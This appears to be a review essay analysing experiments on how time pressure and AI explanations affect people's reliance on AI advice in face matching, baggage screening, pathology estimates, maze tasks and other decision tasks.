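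People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to give their final answer. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their first answer, so a short final period may have given them too little time to be persuaded. If so, time pressure makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see it before studying the image and their own if they have already committed to one.

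Some evidence from studies without deadlines supports this. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people saw the AI's answer either together with the photos or only if it contradicted an answer they had already given. They followed the AI less in the second arrangement, whether its advice was correct or incorrect. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

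The order in which people see the AI's advice and make their own decision also affects how long the task takes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment on people working under time pressure. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments favoured showing the advice second. These findings could both hold if showing the advice first saves time but reduces the protection that an independent look provides.

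In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, people gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. The researchers truthfully told everyone that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

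| Viewing time | Correct before seeing the system's answer | Correct after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system's help raised accuracy more for people who had seen the faces only briefly, narrowing the gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest viewing times from 4.8 percentage points to 2.2. People also changed their answers more often after a short look. They had made more mistakes at first, so an accurate system contradicted them more often. By a rough calculation from these averages, people switched on close to half of the pairs where the system contradicted them, whether they had seen the faces for 2 seconds or 10, which suggests that hurrying did not make them much more willing to defer.

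Participants did not come near 92.3%, the score they would have reached by accepting every answer from the system, at any viewing time. They rejected about half of the system's correct answers that contradicted their own, and accepted some of its wrong ones. When people had described their first answer as a guess, they changed it to match the system on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. They seem to have changed their answers more because they were unsure than because they could tell the system was right.

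It is unclear whether the short viewing time made people accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced the number of correct answers by 44% after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. These results suggest more harm under time pressure, but the differences could easily be due to chance because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment used easier face pairs and found no significant effects, although the results were in the same direction. People did so well alone on those pairs that the system had little room to help them, as with Tunstall and Rice's easy targets.

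Another recent experiment had different results. In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, Van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The advice came from an AI in half the design and from a human expert in the other half. With enough time, people tended to disagree with the AI that was right 60% of the time. Under time pressure they did so less, but they did not rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With a human adviser, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time.

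Van Rossum analysed these choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. Advice mainly moved the tally's starting point. This suggests how a deadline could make people follow advice more without changing their opinion of it. If the limits are 10 steps apart, the image favours neither answer, and the advice moves the start one step from the middle towards the advised answer, the tally reaches that answer 60% of the time. If a hurried person settles for less evidence, so that the limits are only 4 steps apart, the same one-step shift raises this to 75%.

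### An account that fits most of the results

These findings are easier to reconcile if a deadline's effect depends on what it cuts short, how reliable the AI is and how hard the target is to find. A deadline that interrupts people's searches should make them follow the AI more, while one that limits their time to reconsider should make them keep their own answer. Whether following the AI more improves accuracy depends on how accurate it is compared with a person working under the deadline.

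Let *a* be the share of images the AI gets right and *h* the share that a person gets right alone in the time available. If a question has two possible answers and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

When an AI and a person disagree, the AI is right more than half the time if it is more accurate than the person. Rice's group used an aid that was right 95% of the time in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, an experiment with 72 students. When such an aid disagrees with a person who is right 90% of the time, the aid is right in 68% of cases. If hurrying or a harder target reduces the person's accuracy to 70%, that figure rises to 89%.

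The aid in the mouse experiment was right 85% of the time. Based on each group's average accuracy, it would be right in about 38% of its disagreements with unhurried people and 52% of those with hurried people. Even under the deadline, then, its advice in a disagreement would be only about as good as a coin toss, which would explain why hurried people did not follow it more.

The same reasoning gives a prediction for each of the other experiments:

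| Experiment | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, drone targets | Following more under pressure helps only with the reliable aid | As predicted |
| Tunstall and Rice, easy and hard targets | Pressure brings less benefit when targets are easy | As predicted |
| Rieger and Manzey, baggage, advice first | A reliable aid reduces the harm from the deadline | Performance fell with and without an aid |
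| Rieger and Manzey, baggage, advice second | The reliable aid reduces the harm more than the other one | The deadline did no detectable harm with either aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, simulated medical images | A reliable aid reduces the harm from the deadline | As predicted |
| Cao and colleagues, separate time limits | Less time to reconsider means less following | As predicted |
| Hua and colleagues, face matching | Less time to look means more switching and a larger gain | As predicted, though the extra switching was small |
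| Van Rossum, QR-like patterns | Pressure increases following of the 80% AI more than of the 60% AI | Pressure changed only the response to the 60% AI |

The account's successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because it was built partly from the results of Rice, Tunstall and Cao. Of the other five rows, two contradict or nearly contradict it, and a third, the baggage experiment in which advice came second, fits only if even the less reliable aid did better than a hurried person.

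The baggage experiment with advice first is the hardest to explain. Like Rice's participants, its participants had a highly reliable aid and little time to search, yet the aid did not protect them from the effects of time pressure. Perhaps people given 4.5 seconds trusted what they had seen even though they had not had time to look properly. Rice's much tighter limits would have left people with little to trust except the aid. An experiment with the same X-rays and aid but limits from 1 to 10 seconds could test this explanation. It would gain support if people followed the aid most at the shortest limits and wrongly overruled it most often at intermediate ones.

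Van Rossum's result is worrying if it holds up, because it suggests that a deadline can make people more likely to follow a poor AI without helping them use a good one better. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists relied somewhat more on AI estimates under a countdown, so deadlines don't affect only novices.

Weapons are much rarer in real baggage screening than in these experiments. If one bag in 100 contained a weapon, which is more than airports see, the aid from the mouse experiment would correctly flag about 97 weapons in 10,000 bags and wrongly flag about 2,640 safe bags. Only one red signal in 28 would be right. Hügli and colleagues found that screeners' readiness to act on an alarm depended on the share of alarms that were right, so hurried screeners might come to dismiss red signals that the students in the laboratory would have accepted. The green signals would be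 wrong for only about 3 of some 7,260 bags. A screener short of time would therefore have good reason to pass those bags after a glance, and would have almost no chance of finding the three weapons among them.

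## Time limits and pathologists' estimates

In most of the search experiments, people chose between two answers, such as "threat" and "no threat". Pathologists often have to give a number, so a wrong AI output can shift their answer part of the way towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured this shift, with and without a deadline, in 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

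The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tumour tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye. This is difficult because cells differ greatly in size, so the area that tumour cells cover can be a poor guide to their number. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists' estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides. In the most extreme case, the two estimates were 90% and 30%.

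### Ten seconds per image

Each participant estimated 20 images alone and the same 20 with AI two weeks later. In each round, ten of the images came with a 10-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025) analyses what is evidently the same experiment, since the participants, images and procedure match. According to that paper, the researchers chose 10 seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test averaged that long per image. The image and the AI output blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

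The AI was a real program that detected cells, classified them and calculated the percentage. Its developers had trained it on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants saw its percentage, along with one example of a cell it had classified as tumour and one example of a cell it had not. They could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had detected.

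In the results below, error means the distance from the reference standard in percentage points:

| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the first estimate in a regression | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate in a regression | 0.41 | 0.48 |
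| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 | 27.8 |

### Smaller errors, more harmful reversals

With AI, the average error across both conditions fell from 14.4 to 12.0 points, a statistically significant drop. It fell by 3.1 points under the countdown and 1.8 points without it, but chance could explain that difference. Practice may have contributed to the overall improvement, because the round with AI always came second.

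The AI looks less helpful if the question is whether a sample has enough tumour cells for testing. Rosbach and colleagues set the threshold at 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants changed their answer to this question to match the AI's. They corrected a wrong first answer in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct one in 38. Those 38 cases, called negative consultations, make up about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates.

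The average error could still fall because an estimate can improve greatly without crossing the 25% threshold. If the reference standard is 55%, a pathologist who moves from 90% to 60% cuts the error from 35 points to 5 while staying above 25%. A change from 26% to 24% can count as a negative consultation but adds at most 2 points of error.

Across all 560 estimates, the combined error was about 1,360 points lower with AI. The 38 negative consultations ended with an average error of 23.6 points, or about 900 points in total. They could therefore have added at most about 900 points of error, even if all 38 first estimates had been perfect, and improvements in other estimates more than made up for this.

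A laboratory that only needs to know whether to run a test would not benefit from a smaller average error if more samples ended up on the wrong side of the cutoff. However, a split of 38 to 29 could easily occur by chance, so the experiment does not establish that the AI made these decisions worse.

The participants judged research images, and no patient's treatment depended on their estimates. A report quoted in the trade magazine The Pathologist wrongly describes the 7% as "real patients receiving wrong answers". The rate also depends on how often this particular AI put an image on the wrong side of 25%.

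### How much of the movement came from the AI

Participants' final estimates moved further towards the AI's under the countdown. The normalised weight of advice rose statistically significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017). The regression weights changed in the same direction, but the researchers fitted the two conditions separately and did not test the difference between them.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as stronger anchoring. But the pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so ordinary inconsistency between readings also counts as movement. For example, if a pathologist estimates 40% the first time and 50% the second, and the AI's estimate is 70%, the normalised weight is one third even if the pathologist ignored the AI.

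Regression has a similar problem. Suppose people reread the images without any AI output. A regression that includes an AI's estimates would still give those estimates a positive weight, because they help predict how people will judge the same tissue the second time. The weight depends on how much of people's error changes from one reading to the next and how much is a lasting misjudgement of the image.

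In an invented example, the standard deviation is 25 points for the true percentages, 18 for the AI's errors and 17 for people's errors. If half of the variance in people's errors is new with each reading, the AI receives a weight of 0.19 even though people don't see its estimates. If hurrying raises the standard deviation of people's errors to 19, and all the extra variance is new with each reading, the weight rises to 0.25. The figures of 17 and 19 roughly match the participants' unaided errors, but the others are guesses. Even so, the example shows that less consistent readings under a deadline could produce most of the measured rise from 0.41 to 0.48.

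A group that reread the images without AI would have shown how much pathologists' estimates change on a second reading alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* made a similar comparison, though not with images. Doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. Without the hidden condition, all 29 matches might have looked like overreliance.

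The AI probably influenced the pathologists to some extent. *National digital pathology projects in Switzerland* describes a study in which 69 participants estimated tumour cells in ten images, first alone and then with a program's result laid over the image. Their estimates differed less from one another with the program. Seeing the same number on the screen would bring estimates closer together in a way that random changes on a second reading would not.

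Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the reference standard than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants therefore seem to have partly recognised which advice to follow. Taking a second look exaggerates this difference, though, because participants whose first estimate was unusually poor will tend to give a better one, and so move closer to a good AI estimate, even without advice.

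Relying more on the AI under the countdown isn't necessarily a mistake either. If the rise in error from 13.6 to 15.3 was real, hurrying made the participants' own estimates less accurate, while the AI's estimates stayed the same. In the invented example, the most accurate weighted average of the participant's and the AI's estimates would give the AI a weight of 0.47 without a deadline and 0.53 with one.

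### Equally frequent errors, but larger ones

The countdown did not change the number of negative consultations, but the average error in those consultations rose by 8.4 points. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. This can happen because the count depends only on whether an estimate crossed 25%. For example, if the reference standard is 10% and two pathologists raise their estimates from 15%, one to 30% and the other to 50%, each adds one negative consultation, but their final errors are 20 and 40 points.

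Either error would send the same unsuitable sample for direct sequencing. The size of the error matters more when doctors use the percentage itself, for example to judge how much cancer remains after treatment given before surgery.

The evidence for greater severity is weak, because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. Rosbach and colleagues reported only descriptive statistics for these cases, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points lower under the countdown to 21 points higher. The equal counts don't rule out a change in frequency either, since the data are compatible with a difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

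The rise in reliance is also too small to explain the increase. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, gives the normalised weight in these cases as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If a pathologist's first estimate is 40 points from the AI's, an extra weight of 0.07 moves the final estimate less than 3 points closer to the AI's. Poorer first estimates may account for some of the remaining difference. The choice of images may also contribute, because a few extra negative consultations on an image that the AI badly misjudged would raise the average. The researchers have published the participants' answers, so others could test these explanations.

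A countdown also differs from a heavy caseload. A pathologist with 60 samples to read before the end of the day can spend five seconds on an obvious one and two minutes on a doubtful one. The experiment allowed 10 seconds for every image, which may exaggerate the harm on difficult images. But ten timed images cannot reproduce the tiredness that builds up over a day.

The AI's percentage always appeared with example cells, and participants could also choose to see coloured dots. These explanations may have made participants trust the AI more, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, or the dots may have helped them notice cells the AI had misclassified. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of the percentage.

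### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants moved their estimates less towards the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15. The normalised weight was about 0.06 lower with each higher band, a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners. Moving less can also mean ignoring good advice, and the researchers did not separate good advice from bad in this analysis.

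After each estimate, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The normalised weight was 0.03 lower for each additional point of confidence in the first estimate, a borderline result (*p* = 0.050), and 0.08 higher for each additional point in the AI-assisted estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more closely. But participants rated their confidence after settling on an answer, so it is just as plausible that finishing close to the AI's figure made them more confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. In the AI round, it was almost the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65).

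### When the AI shares the reader's mistake

If a pathologist estimates 35% when the reference standard is 10%, and the AI then estimates 40%, the pathologist has little reason to reconsider. This is false confirmation, in which a wrong AI output supports a wrong first opinion. It differs from a negative consultation, in which a wrong AI output leads the pathologist to abandon a correct first opinion.

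Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted such cases among 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians answered alone and, at least two weeks later, with an AI output and an explanation:

| First answer and AI output | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 795 | 58 |
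| Only the clinician right | 82 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 199 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 19 | 131 |

The 131 false confirmations outnumbered the 64 negative consultations by two to one and made up almost a third of all final errors. Switching, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and *d′* leave out false confirmations because they use only the cases in which the clinician and the AI gave different answers. The traditional overreliance rate includes false confirmations but combines them with negative consultations.

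False confirmation was especially common among the 20 least accurate clinicians, who made more mistakes on their own that the AI could then confirm. They had 37 false confirmations and 6 negative consultations, while the 15 most accurate clinicians had 12 of each.

In the table, clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases when the AI agreed with it and in 44% when the AI contradicted it. The AI, rather than rereading, therefore probably caused most of the 64 negative consultations, although the images it got wrong may also have been harder. It is less clear how many of the 131 false confirmations it caused, because some clinicians would have repeated their mistake without AI.

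*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examines whether pathologists gave the AI more weight when it shared their mistake. Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 points. In these cases, for every 10 points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 6 points from the AI's.

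The researchers point out that this would also happen if participants gave all advice the same weight. They therefore compared two groups of cases. In 78 cases, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of a participant's wrong first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the other 139, it was further away. The AI's weight was 0.60 and average confidence was 3.87 in the close cases, compared with 0.43 and 3.24 in the distant ones. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pathologists favoured advice that confirmed their errors.

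The difference in weights is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Regression weights are especially unreliable here because the two estimates are so close together. The selection of cases may also have exaggerated the difference, because the researchers excluded close cases in which the final estimate erred in the opposite direction from the AI's but kept such cases in the distant group. The higher confidence is hard to interpret because they did not report how confident participants were about the same images without AI.

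Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen this bias, but concluded that it had weakened it. Their evidence was that the slope in the first analysis, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If people give the AI a constant weight *w*, then

distance from the AI afterwards = (1 − *w*) × distance from the AI before

so the two slopes correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. A lower slope is therefore what a general increase in reliance would produce, whether or not the AI confirmed a mistake. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of close and distant advice for each time condition, and the difference between the slopes could itself be due to chance.

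The effect of a deadline on false confirmation is therefore still unknown. A deadline could make false confirmation more common even if people responded to advice exactly as before, because hurried readers may make more mistakes on their own, leaving more for the AI to confirm.

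## When explanations help people catch AI errors

The coloured dots in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment could have helped pathologists notice the AI's mistakes or made them trust it more. Researchers have an account of each effect. According to the cost-of-checking account, an explanation helps if it makes an AI output easier to verify. According to the persuasion account, an explanation works as an argument for the AI's answer, so people accept the answer more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

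If an explanation makes checking easier, people should follow fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, which raises *d′*, the measure of how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones. If an explanation persuades, people should follow more outputs of both kinds, which changes only *c*, their general readiness to accept advice. Either effect can raise overall accuracy when the AI is usually right, so distinguishing between the two accounts requires separate results for right and wrong outputs.

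### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that a person who receives an AI output can accept it, check it or do the task alone. People weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them, though not necessarily consciously. Accepting takes no effort, so an explanation will change behaviour only if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

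By this reasoning, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations were as hard to check as the task itself. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated a meal's calories from a photo. To check the AI's ingredient list, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

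Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 online workers in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. The researchers compared several ways of showing that path in hard mazes:

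| Explanation | What people saw when the AI was wrong | Following of wrong suggestions, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written directions | A list of steps ("left, left, up"), one of them through a wall | No detectable difference |
| Highlighted path | A line drawn on the maze, crossing a wall | Lower |
| Interrupted path | A line that stopped at the wall | Lower |
| Two-colour path | A line that turned blue after the wall | Lower, with no wrong suggestions followed |

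The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes far less work than exploring dead ends in a maze 50 squares wide.

The highlighted path had a large effect in hard mazes. If the paper's estimates are log-odds, as seems likely from their size, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. That difference would reduce overreliance from 60% to about 21%. The main analysis covered only wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy in hard mazes also rose, so the path can't have led people to reject many correct ones.

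The studies are less convincing about when explanations fail to help. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that highlighted paths made no difference in easy mazes, as they had predicted, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be large in either direction. In medium mazes, the highlighted path had no clear advantage over no explanation, but it beat written directions by as much as in hard mazes. Since written directions did no better than no explanation, the path probably helped in medium mazes too.

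The perfect result for the two-colour path comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. It also depended on the simulation, because a real program that could tell where its path had crossed a wall could have corrected its answer instead of colouring the line. The plain highlighted path is a fairer test because people had to find the mistake themselves. They had first practised on mazes with feedback, which gave them a chance to learn what a mistake looked like.

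### What a check is worth

The account also predicts that people will check more when a right answer is worth more. In another of the maze studies, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions for the 50-cent bonus. Highlighted paths still reduced overreliance in this study, so they can help even when people have a financial reason to be careful.

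The earlier model of rare errors can be extended to capture this trade-off. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a check corrects an error with probability *q* and a right answer is worth *v*, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *v* > the cost of checking

If the AI is wrong on one maze in five and checking always catches the error, a check is worth 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. If the AI is wrong on one maze in a hundred, a check is worth only half a cent with the larger bonus. By this reasoning, explanations for very accurate systems have to be almost effortless to check, unless people care about being right for reasons besides the bonus, as a doctor does.

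In the last maze study, 76 people could solve a maze alone for a set amount or accept less pay for the AI's help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), they gave up more money for help with harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This fits the idea that people value an explanation for the effort it saves. However, the explanation might have saved effort by helping them accept the AI's answer quickly.

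### Heatmaps on noisy photographs

A maze path is an unusually good explanation because anyone can see whether it is valid. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps, one of the most common explanations for image classifiers. Thirty-four people identified objects such as boats, dogs and chairs in 240 photos obscured by visual noise. For each photo, they had six seconds to choose one of four answers. They then saw it again with the AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and answered a second time. The AI's answer came with a heatmap for half of the photos.

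Heatmaps did not significantly affect how well people resisted the AI's wrong answers. Nor did they make people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and their own answer had been wrong. The experiment was small, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. On the photos that took the most mental effort, the data are compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 36% rise in the odds of a correct final answer.

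The researchers measured mental effort with electrodes on the scalp. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone on photos that took little effort. When photos took more effort, people followed the AI's wrong answers much more often, and their final answers were less accurate than the AI's own.

The researchers' method of counting overreliance probably exaggerates this contrast. They included cases in which someone switched from their own wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, but left out cases in which someone kept their own wrong answer. Suppose the AI is wrong on ten difficult photos, and a person is initially right on four and wrong in a different way on six. If the person keeps three of the four right answers, relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 75%, by the usual definition. If the person also adopts the AI's answer on three of the other six, the adapted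 measure falls to 3/7, or 43%. Switches from one wrong answer to another will be more common on hard photos, because people make more mistakes on them.

Heatmaps failed to help for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they often mark a sensible region even when the AI is wrong. If an AI mistakes a dog for a cat, for instance, the heatmap might cover the animal's head, where someone would expect it for a correct answer. This fits Kim and colleagues' bird experiments, in which people accepted most of the wrong AI outputs they saw with heatmaps.

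Zhang and colleagues had expected heatmaps to be more useful when the AI was right, by drawing attention to an object that people had overlooked, such as an aircraft hidden in the noise. They think photos with such objects were too rare to affect the average. A heatmap can thus make an object easier to find without helping people notice the AI's mistakes.

### Checking an answer without knowing it

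An experiment without images seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers analysed only the biographies the AI got wrong. They rated a biography as difficult if people who read it without AI disagreed about the answer.

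On easy biographies, people who saw which words influenced the AI's suggestions followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not, but on the hardest biographies they followed slightly more. In the mazes, explanations had the clearest benefit on the hardest tasks.

In the two experiments, a difficult maze takes a long time to solve but has one certain solution, while a difficult biography is ambiguous, and reading it for longer may not help. A person can also see that a path crosses a wall without knowing which exit is right. But a reader can't tell that the word "patients" is poor evidence that someone is a surgeon without some idea of what other job the person might have. Highlighted words therefore help most when readers could have answered correctly on their own.

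The biography result is less certain than the contrast suggests. The AI made people choose the wrong profession it suggested more often than they did without AI, but explanations did not significantly change the size of that increase at any level of difficulty. The interaction between explanations and difficulty was significant (*p* = 0.039), but it is based on only 14 biographies.

Medical images contain both kinds of difficulty. A radiologist can quickly check a box around a suspected nodule because it shows where to look, but deciding whether the pale spot is a nodule may still be hard. An output of "Normal" has no equivalent of the maze path, because no single part of the film proves that the rest contains no tumour. The radiologist still has to search all of it. This difference in effort may explain why the British screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study dismissed many false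 marks but missed cancers the program had left unmarked.

### Human explanations presented as the AI's

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, asked whether people would do better with the kinds of explanation humans give each other. The study used satellite photos of buildings before and after natural disasters. Analysts judge damage in these photos from signs such as collapsed roofs, surrounding water and nearby debris.

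In the first of two studies, participants assessed the damage and explained their judgement as convincingly as they could, using various tools to mark the images and write about them. The researchers identified four main strategies in these explanations. In the second study, they showed the explanations to other people doing the same task and presented them as the work of an AI.

Explanations that gave causes improved people's accuracy and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately when its assessment was wrong. For example, an explanation might attribute damage to floodwater around a house, which gives the viewer something definite to look for in the photo. If there is no water, the viewer can see that the explanation is wrong.

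The causal explanations also misled people in some cases where the AI gave the correct level of damage but pointed to the wrong part of the image. They could lead people to invent incorrect reasons for the assessment. A reliance measure would count the final answer as a success, even though the person had misunderstood the image. That misunderstanding would be a problem for an emergency team that needed to know which building had collapsed.

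Morrison and colleagues describe their findings as initial insights. Their method is also a limited test of AI explanations, because a person's explanation reflects how that person read the photo, and an AI may have used different evidence. Still, it can show which kinds of explanation would be worth building.

### When an explanation works as persuasion

The car-price experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the clearest support for the persuasion account. The 240 participants used photographs, a list of specifications and the asking price to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, so the task was only partly visual. An AI gave an overall verdict that was right for 75% of the cars.

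Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict. Separately, some saw two more AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether these two verdicts agreed or disagreed, so participants could not tell from agreement whether the overall verdict was correct.

| What people saw | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts |
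|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Separate verdicts agreed but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Separate verdicts agreed and shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Written explanations slightly increased correct decisions, as described earlier, but did not help people catch errors. The increase came from people following the AI's correct verdicts more often. However, the data do not show that explanations affected responses to correct verdicts more than to wrong ones, so explanations may have made people slightly more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

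Agreement had a much larger effect. When people could see that the photo-based and specification-based verdicts matched, they followed correct overall verdicts 9 percentage points more often and wrong ones 12.5 points more often, so the share of errors they caught fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing, even though it might seem like a clear reason to look at the car again.

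It is debatable whether people who followed agreeing verdicts were unreasonable. Agreement between two assessments is often good evidence in everyday life, and participants received no feedback that could have shown them it was useless here. However, both verdicts came from one language model, GPT-5.1, answering two questions. It could make the same mistake twice, so the agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

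Participants also had good reason to follow the AI more often. Their decisions were correct 61.8% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the condition, but would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI verdict. Persuading them to follow the AI therefore improved their results.

### More persuasive text did not persuade more

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones might increase reliance further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a non-visual experiment. The 320 participants read tables of facts about people and predicted either each person's income bracket or whether the person had passed a course. A language model supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

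People followed the AI more often when its predictions came with neutral explanations than when they saw predictions alone. This was true for both right and wrong predictions, and in some conditions the increase was larger for wrong ones. The extremely persuasive text did not make people follow the AI any more often than the neutral explanations did, and it slowed them down. The researchers suggest that people may not have found it convincing. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

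Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. These results fit a modest version of the persuasion account, in which a plausible reason makes people more willing to accept an answer, but more forceful language has no further effect. They also fit an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited in Marusich and colleagues, which found that explanations typically did not improve decisions compared with showing the AI's prediction alone.

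### Written explanations of pictures and of arguments

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in a visual task and a verbal one. The visual task used Raven-style puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece.

In a first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap. Their accuracy at the three stages was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8%, so adding the explanation did not improve accuracy. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw it. The researchers found no significant evidence that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right.

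A second experiment gave 100 people ten puzzles each, with 20 people per condition. A further 80 people answered ten questions from a law school admission test, again with 20 per condition. These questions tested logical reasoning in text, so this part was non-visual. In both tasks, the AI was right on six questions and wrong on four:

| Task and form of support | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
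|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability for each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions (non-visual), AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions, probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

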